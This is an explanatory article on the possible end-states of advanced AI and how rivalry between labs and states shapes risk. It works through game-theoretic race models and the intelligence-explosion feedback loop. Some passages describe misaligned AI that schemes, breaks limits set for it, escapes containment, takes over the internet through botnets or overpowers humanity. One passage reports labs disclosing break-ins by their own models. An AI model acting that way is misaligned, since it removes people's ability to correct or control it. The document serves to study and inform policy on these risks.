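# Dystopian and utopian outcomes of advanced AI: extinction after a fast takeoff, gradual decline and stagnation, permanent totalitarian rule, and flourishing

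## What the possible outcomes are

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave the world in one of several very different end-states, meaning conditions that persist after advanced AI has arrived, rather than events on the way there, such as a war. AI could kill or overpower humanity soon after a sudden jump in ability. People could gradually lose influence over their own societies. Progress could stall. A small group could use AI to take power and keep it permanently. Or AI could bring lasting abundance, health and freedom.

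### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. No system has reached AGI yet. By December 2026, though, AI systems write software, solve competition mathematics and settle open research questions. One of OpenAI's models refuted the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the summary of its reasoning alone ran to 125 pages, according to the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

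Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour depart from what its makers intended, which can mean anything from laziness to plotting. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that current models show only "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of its instructions and miss their point, or pursue its task so eagerly that it breaks limits any sensible person would have respected. It mostly does not pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak offers this as an impression, and he accepts that scheming could still emerge in more capable systems. The best-known extinction scenarios depend on scheming, but bounded misalignment could still do great harm once people give AI high-stakes work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems that matter.

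Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, although the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, uses "fast" only for an AI that doubles its power in hours or days. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and that research produces better AI at a rising rate.

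Stagnation is a long or permanent halt in scientific, economic or moral progress without extinction. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes stable for a very long time. A world dictatorship that banned research would be an example of both.

### Three ways of sorting the outcomes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts outcomes by how much of humanity's future they would destroy. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

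- Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse for good, level off, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle.
- Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. Only a small part of the possible value comes about, and nobody can feasibly put it right.
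- Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity in good shape and later loses its prospects for good.

Stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction because both can forfeit most of humanity's potential future. To show how much is at stake, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between the first two, but Parfit saw a larger one between the last two because only total extinction ends all later history. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives in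 expectation.

The sum depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether the person exists now or might exist in a million years. Someone who rejects the second assumption has much less reason to treat a comfortable plateau as a catastrophe. Bostrom also points to other grounds for concern, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built, but these don't lead to a comparable figure.

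Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not *Homo sapiens* in particular, so machines that replaced people would not automatically count as extinction. If the machines led good lives, there might be no catastrophe. If they had no conscious experience, the result would be a flawed realisation, a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Totalitarian rule can fall into either of two classes. A world regime that blocks new technology is a case of permanent stagnation, while one that masters technology and oppresses its subjects fits better under flawed realisation. Bostrom notes that the first two classes are purely descriptive and the last two require a value judgement, so people who agree on every fact about a future may still disagree on whether it is a catastrophe.

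Tegmark focuses more on who exists and who rules. He begins by asking readers whether superintelligence should exist at all, whether humans should survive or give way to something else, whether people or machines should be in control, and whether the machines should be conscious. His twelve "aftermath scenarios" are different combinations of answers.

- In five of them people live alongside superintelligence. Property rights keep the peace in the *libertarian utopia*. A *benevolent dictator* AI enforces strict rules that most people welcome, and a *protector god* intervenes so discreetly that many doubt it exists. A *zookeeper* AI keeps some humans around, who lament their fate. In the *enslaved god* scenario humans confine the AI and use it for good or ill.
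- In four, humanity survives and something prevents superintelligence, or any further superintelligence. A *gatekeeper* AI exists only to stop rivals from emerging. A surveillance state bans the research (*1984*). Society returns to pre-industrial farming (*reversion*). Or, in the *egalitarian utopia*, people have abolished property and have little incentive to build one.
- In the remaining three, humans die out. *Conquerors* get rid of them, *descendants* replace them so gracefully that people see the machines as worthy heirs, and in *self-destruction* humanity kills itself by other means first.

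Some of these outcomes may not be permanent. Tegmark asks why a balance of power between several superintelligences should hold for millennia, and why they would respect the property of people they do not need. Even law-abiding machines could persuade landowners to sell. He expects reversion to give humanity somewhat more than a thousand years before people eventually return to high technology or go extinct.

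*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, gives a shorter list. If progress in AI stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle, and AI ends up rather like nuclear power, useful but well short of early hopes. If progress doesn't stall and civilisation recognisably continues, the world is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia. In Futurama, AI remains a tool and does about as much good as the industrial revolution. In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology serves surveillance, enriches a tiny elite and removes an old check on oppression, people's ability to refuse orders. If civilisation does not recognisably continue, superintelligent AIs either look after people (Singularia) or wipe them out (Paperclipalypse, named after the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips).

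Aaronson and Barak modeled this list on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo about five possible worlds in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so exactly one of them is real. Aaronson and Barak concede that their own worlds can mix, that humanity could move from one to another, and that the same future could be Futurama to one person and AI-Dystopia to another. When John Preskill asked in the comments where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson answered that it depended on whether one regards that life as heaven, hell or neither.

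AI-Fizzle fits events so far the least well. In "Plateau", a similar scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks, and a shortage of data limits progress. That is hard to reconcile with an AI model's refutation of the unit-distance conjecture. Progress could still plateau later, and stagnation could also have political causes unrelated to what the technology can do.

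### Is a benevolent AI ruler a good outcome?

The three schemes differ most over a future in which people are safe, rich and no longer in charge. Aaronson and Barak count Singularia, where AIs act toward people "like benevolent gods", among the good worlds on their list. Three years later, they had publicly taken opposite sides.

In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson describes a single superintelligence that meets everyone's material needs and leaves people free to do anything except harm one another, curtail one another's freedom or build a rival AI that could overthrow it. He would accept this future "in a heartbeat", given the realistic alternatives. Barak rejects it in a 2026 essay because he thinks a future controlled by AI, or by a few unelected humans, is not a good one even if everybody is well off.

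Tegmark's account of the benevolent dictator contains two complaints. The first is that life there feels pointless, since the AI has already made every discovery and meets every need on request. Aaronson replies that most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, and that the minority who find it in being needed should "get over" themselves. The second complaint is that citizens who want a say in how their society works keep quiet, because challenging the ruler would be suicidal. Aaronson's reply doesn't address this complaint, which Barak shares. Aaronson and Barak mainly disagree about whether self-government matters in itself or only as a means to good lives. They may also differ on what the alternatives are, since Aaronson explicitly accepts the benevolent dictator only in comparison with worse options.

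Bostrom worries about a civilisation that reaches technological maturity while split into competing factions, because war, economic competition or a wasteful race into space could then erode everything it had gained. The transition to maturity may be humanity's last chance to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This argument for unity does not by itself favour an AI ruler, since a singleton could also be democratic. Tegmark reports that friends and colleagues reached no consensus on which of his twelve scenarios is desirable, and that people who liked one usually found something in it that bothered them.

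### Four questions to ask of every path

To understand how the world might reach a particular future, it helps to ask how fast events unfold, who ends up in control, whether anyone intends them, and whether people can undo them. Sorting futures by value, as Bostrom does, or by who survives explains little about how they come about.

A faster takeoff leaves people less time to react and may also affect how many powers remain at the end. Tegmark expects a rapid intelligence explosion to produce a single world power, and one lasting years or decades to leave several in balance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, people who doubted a sudden AI takeover would say that warning signs would come first, such as AI agents that escape containment and hack websites. Signs of roughly that sort have now appeared. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported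 in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own advanced models. A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it, and Axios reports that the industry's leaders are fighting over, among other things, whether the US government could slow the race in an emergency.

The same leaders disagree about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI widely or to contain it. Barak thinks neither extreme works. Limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Distributing them widely makes misuse easier. It is also possible for nobody in particular to be in control. In Tegmark's *1984* scenario, power belongs to a bureaucracy that lasts partly because no individual can change its rules.

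Intention matters because laws and threats work best on people who are planning something. Seizing power takes intent, but many disasters happen without anyone planning them. Tegmark's example is accidental nuclear war, which no reasonable leader wants. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. Barak suspects that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of job losses, security incidents, political backlash and international tension, much as the First World War became four years of global conflict that no party intended.

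Finally, the outcomes differ in whether people could reverse them. Extinction is irreversible, and whether people could reverse the others depends on what powers they keep. Barak argues that a "permanent underclass" of people whose labour has lost its value could not last in a working democracy, because voters would force the government to respond. That argument fails without a working democracy. Bostrom gives a more general reason to care about reversibility: humanity may be badly wrong about what it wants. Even if a perfectly reliable genie granted a wish that everyone agreed on, the wish could be a terrible mistake. This is an argument against any ruler that nobody can remove, even a kind one.

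Rough answers for the five end-states look like this:

| End-state | How fast? | Who ends up in control? | Does anyone intend it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control after a fast takeoff | Months or a few years | Misaligned AI | Almost nobody | Extinction, no; loss of control, probably not |
| Gradual disempowerment (the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people) | Years to decades | AI systems and the institutions that run on them | No | Early on, yes; later it gets harder |
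| Stagnation | Slow, or sudden after a collapse or a ban | Existing powers, or a regime that blocks change | Usually not, but a ban would be deliberate | Often, unless a regime enforces it |
| Permanent totalitarian rule | Possibly quick to begin, slower to secure | A small group, or a bureaucracy | Yes, those who seize power | Past regimes fell; AI could make that much harder |
| Flourishing | Probably years to decades | People in general or, more controversially, a benevolent AI | Yes, most people | Ideally yes; under an AI ruler, perhaps not |

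## How competition leads developers and states to accept more risk

Almost nobody wants extinction or a slow loss of human influence, but rivals can still bring about either one. This would be a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than one they could have reached by agreement. Race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety, contribute to several of the bad outcomes. A developer in a hurry tests its systems less, which makes loss of control more likely. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose out to one that replaces them. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else has a reason to put AI, and the power that comes with it, in a few trusted hands.

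### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

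A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to be careful, but the rival can overtake by being less careful. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has to go just below s − d to win. It can then do one of two things:

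- Overtake, which succeeds with probability of about s − d and is therefore worth about s − d.
- Hold back and let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e).

The rival gains by overtaking when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore set safety no higher than d/e (or 1, if d/e is larger than 1) without giving the rival a reason to cut corners.

With a lead of d = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. At e = 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution and the risk disappears. The teams' skills are the same in all three cases, and only how much they mind losing changes. With no lead, disaster is certain for any enmity above zero, even though either team could have built a safe AI.

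More teams usually make things worse. Suppose abilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ, so that a large µ means skill counts for more than corner-cutting. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own ability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
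| Everyone's ability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

When every team knows all the teams' abilities, extra teams increase the danger because they tend to shrink the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case and also when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The second claim is slightly too strong, because with µ = 5 and e = 1 the risk in that case is zero with either two teams or five. They also point out an exception when each team knows only its own ability. The weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

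More surprisingly, the formulas show that risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, whatever the combination of values. For such a team, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning but adds risk in cases where it would have won anyway. In the two-team column above, these effects cancel out even at full safety, so neither team has a reason to cut corners, but a team that learns its rival is close behind does have a reason. More knowledge doesn't always increase the risk, though. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each knows only its own ability and 67% if each knows both.

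In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to total ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now test each other's released models, which moves them away from total ignorance, the safest row of the table.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, but goes for the hare if they doubt the other will cooperate.

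The same race model can produce either game. Suppose two equally able teams each choose between full safety and a shortcut that adds a 10% risk of disaster. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

| Choices | Payoffs at e = 1 | Payoffs at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.50 each | 0.95 each |
| Both take the shortcut | 0.45 each | 0.86 each |
| Only one takes it | 0.90 for that team, 0 for the careful one | 0.90 for that team, 0.81 for the careful one |

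At e = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each team does better by taking the shortcut, whatever its rival does. At e = 0.1 it is a stag hunt, because a team that trusts its rival to be careful gets 0.95 by staying careful too and only 0.90 by taking the shortcut. A team with a careful rival gains from the shortcut whenever the added risk is below e/2, so bitter enemies would accept almost any shortcut with less than a 50% chance of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

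A stag hunt also requires a reasonably clear line between careful and careless development. If teams can reduce safety a little at a time, a team can always gain from a small enough cut, and evenly matched teams end up with no safety at all.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms face no danger as long as the more capable one stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

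- If the hazard is low, racing is the only stable outcome.
- If it is high, racing is not stable but pacing is: the leading firm waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.
- In between, both are stable. This is a stag hunt, since the firms do at least as well by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

At the lowest hazards, both firms earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma. Racing may still be bad for everyone else, since the firms in the model count only their own profits. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race can still occur even when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development.

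Which game AI companies are in depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they mind losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported his call to slow down. Their support doesn't prove that the companies are in a stag hunt, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everybody to slow down. In a stag hunt, a company would also stay slow once it was sure that its rivals had slowed. The leading American companies probably would if their leaders believe what they say about the danger, which would put them closer to a stag hunt.

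In a stag hunt, it may be enough to reassure each side that the others are cooperating, for example by letting outside inspectors check. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not make cheating less attractive, so an agreement needs penalties.

### How much danger could a race add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model how racing between labs raises the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. When they race, they put half of it into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every lab's research share at the level that is best for the labs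 as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

Time helps because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Racing labs have little of that knowledge when they need it most, because progress accelerates and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. In this model, slowing down reduces risk more than devoting more computing power to safety does. Forcing every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% only reduces the risk from 75% to 53.6%.

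The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look*. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race, so the model is not evidence that real labs would. The common rule is close to a halt, since the model's formula for arrival dates implies that a lab taking 69 months would have to give capability research less than a thousandth of its computing power.

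The model is more useful for separating two motives. A lab goes too fast partly because it bears only a share of the hazard it creates, and partly because it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that risk is 25%. These shares depend on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. Making labs answer for the harm they risk would therefore help a good deal, but they would still have a reason to hurry as long as there is a prize for finishing first.

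Openness is safer in both of these recent models, whereas ignorance is safest in the 2013 model, because the models differ in what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, and learning that a rival is close can only encourage them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and react, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to follow. If it can hide its progress until it releases a product, it gains a longer lead before anybody reacts, and pacing is harder to sustain. Gan considers labs that publish all their research findings immediately. None of them can then get ahead, so they slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

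Experiments give some idea of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depend mainly on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into a similar race and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did. In its two-company version, the unsafe choice brings a larger reward in every round, whatever the rival does. Only the winner risks a setback at the end, and that risk depends on how many unsafe choices it made. The game therefore leaves out a disaster that hits everyone, which is the main reason for restraint in the other models, so it may overstate how reckless people would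 be if they all stood to lose.

### Pressure on companies

AI companies have worried for years that competition could lead developers to accept more risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a late-stage race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions".

The clearest evidence that competition changes what companies do comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The third version, released in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, according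 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This was only part of the reasoning, but it is almost exactly what the race model predicts of a leader with a close rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

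An independent monitoring group estimated in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Less than two months earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. Amodei attributes the industry's acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, so competition is not the only explanation. But companies still choose whether to go faster when they can, and those in a race usually do.

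There is also evidence on the other side. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause costs money, and a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to accept that. However, Anthropic could continue development while releases are paused, so a rival that cannot see inside the company has to guess whether it has slowed down or is quietly extending its lead.

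Competitive pressure persists despite an industry-wide safety agreement. In September, six firms, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast firms develop AI. Gan argues that such audits can reduce risk but won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

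### Pressure on states

Rival states may have more reason than rival companies to fear second place. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to then develop weapons that can disable any opponent with little loss to itself. For someone who believes this, a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, so e is close to 1.

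The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence think that winning the race would bring no benefit, only a disaster that would be much the same whoever caused it. Much of the disagreement over whether to race is about whether the winner could keep control.

President Trump's public position in September 2026 was close to the dominance doctrine. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" in a post quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), and added that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Even a leader who takes the danger seriously can put a high value on beating a particular rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei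 (2026) argues for slowing down but insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The two presidents met later that month. Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). They agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Such a channel can prevent a misunderstanding from escalating, but it gives neither country a reason to slow down. Based on that month's events, the two governments seem closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the American companies do. But if Trump means what he wrote, he may not want a joint slowdown even if China could guarantee its side, in which case the two governments have no shared goal to coordinate on.

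### Could competition make AI safer?

Amodei thinks companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt and attracts staff who care about responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

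Some safety practices have spread. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and those frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic gave up its promise to stop, the part of its framework that could have set it back the most in a race. Competition seems to spread precautions that are easy to adopt or that attract customers and recruits, and to weaken those that would make a company lose its lead.

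Anthropic's commercial success shows at least that a reputation for safety doesn't have to ruin a company. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and has had two profitable quarters in a row, but he thinks regulation has to change what the market rewards, rather than leaving the industry to police itself. He calls a few unencumbered companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

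A related argument is that a careful company should be in front, because it can use its lead to take more precautions. The race model partly supports this, since a longer lead allows more safety, but a company that is catching up can raise the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 with e = 1, and a careful newcomer closes to within 0.1 of it. The risk rises from 70% to 90%, and it falls below 70% only if the newcomer then builds a lead of more than 0.3 and uses it for safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though he says a leading company can also do more to raise others' standards.

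Anthropic's pause on releases is a chance to see whether a leader will use its lead this way and whether others will follow. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

Others doubt that the race between the United States and China is as decisive as politicians claim. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* Amadori and colleagues cite, points out that the strong version of this claim rests on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. If either is false, coming second means a commercial setback rather than conquest, and e is much lower. He grants that a lasting advantage is plausible at some point. The recent acceleration makes the first assumption more credible, but it is little evidence for or against the second.

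The race can also be dangerous if it is mostly imagined, because in a stag hunt each side will race if it believes the other is racing. Distrust is already affecting how people interpret proposals to slow down. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's plan was an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead" as Chinese models catch up.

As Babic's complaint suggests, a government that believes in the dominance doctrine has little reason to agree to a slowdown that would keep its country in second place. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader may wait, but the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. Amodei, by contrast, wants to preserve the American lead and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

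## How AI research could speed itself up

The dominance doctrine predicts an ever-growing lead, which is plausible only if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and does so more and more as it improves. AI already helps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports one Anthropic researcher's recollection that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI has led them to try far more ideas. An intelligence explosion would also require each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

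### The feedback loop

1. AI takes over tasks in AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, and eventually choosing which experiments are worth running.
2. The research produces better software, meaning training methods and model designs that get more ability out of the same chips.
3. Better software makes each AI researcher more capable. It also makes each one cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more of them.
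4. This larger and better workforce does more research, which leads back to step 2.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the mental work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than that done by humans. It also estimates that each year, up to early 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs rose about 4.5-fold, better training algorithms contributed another factor of 3, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a further factor of 3. This growth hardly affects the total while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, but once AI's share is comparable to the human share, the total grows at nearly AI's pace.

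AI research consists of many jobs, and AI is better at some than at others. The research group Epoch AI lists more than sixty of them and rates how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. The jobs left to people limit the overall speedup. If those jobs took a tenth of the time before automation, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

### When growth speeds up

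A simple equation describes the loop:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·R^m

A is the level of software, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent m accounts for researchers partly repeating one another's work. With m = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b accounts for people finding the easy ideas first. With b = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29% for the same research effort.

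Suppose AI does all the research, so that R is proportional to A. Software's percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−b). This rate rises over time if r = m/b is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1.

With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time software doubles, the additional effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the scarcity of ideas multiplies it by 0.71. Together they multiply it by 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first took four months, software would become infinitely good after five years. That is impossible, so the equation must break down at some point, but software could improve enormously before it does.

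With b = 0.75, r is 0.8. Ideas now run out faster than the workforce grows, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The table gives the time needed for several doublings, measured in multiples of the first:

| Case | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| r = 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
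| r = 0.8 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 63.9 |

The cases differ hugely after twenty doublings, but so little after five that an observer could watch software improve thirtyfold and still struggle to tell which case applied. Even with r below 1, AI that suddenly took over all research could produce a burst of fast progress before the slowdown became noticeable.

### Estimates of r and the limits of computing power

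In this equation, when research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort, so we can estimate it from past growth. If software efficiency triples each year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates for training algorithms, and research effort doubles each year, r is about 1.6. If effort grows fivefold each year, r is about 0.7. The estimate therefore depends on how we measure effort, for example whether we count only researchers or also the chips they use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind this debate is less reliable than most people realise and want experiments to improve it.

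Chips matter because researchers need them to test ideas. Suppose labour and computing power count equally, so that research effort R is the square root of their product, and the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the AI workforce then raises R by only about 41%, and r has to exceed 2 for growth to speed up. In the r = 1.2 case, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less. The chip limit would slow progress less if better software also let researchers learn more from each experiment, or if companies kept adding chips.

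Tom Davidson, who has studied this loop at the research organisation Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that recent evidence has convinced him that a moderate gain in AI capability adds much more research labour than he used to think. His view has changed less on whether more labour helps when chips are scarce. Research has sped up about twofold without stalling, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power could still slow it later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow without bigger training runs. He concludes that it "still could go either way" whether progress would keep accelerating by itself, so he doesn't treat r as safely above or below 1.

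Davidson also separates two conclusions that people often conflate. He thinks there is now much stronger evidence that AI may soon automate AI research, but only moderately stronger evidence that automated research may then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, a pace he thinks the world couldn't handle.

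### What METR found at Anthropic

Davidson is responding to evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the figure of a twofold speed-up that made the news in early November. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, though METR neither asked for nor received access to them. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

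Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

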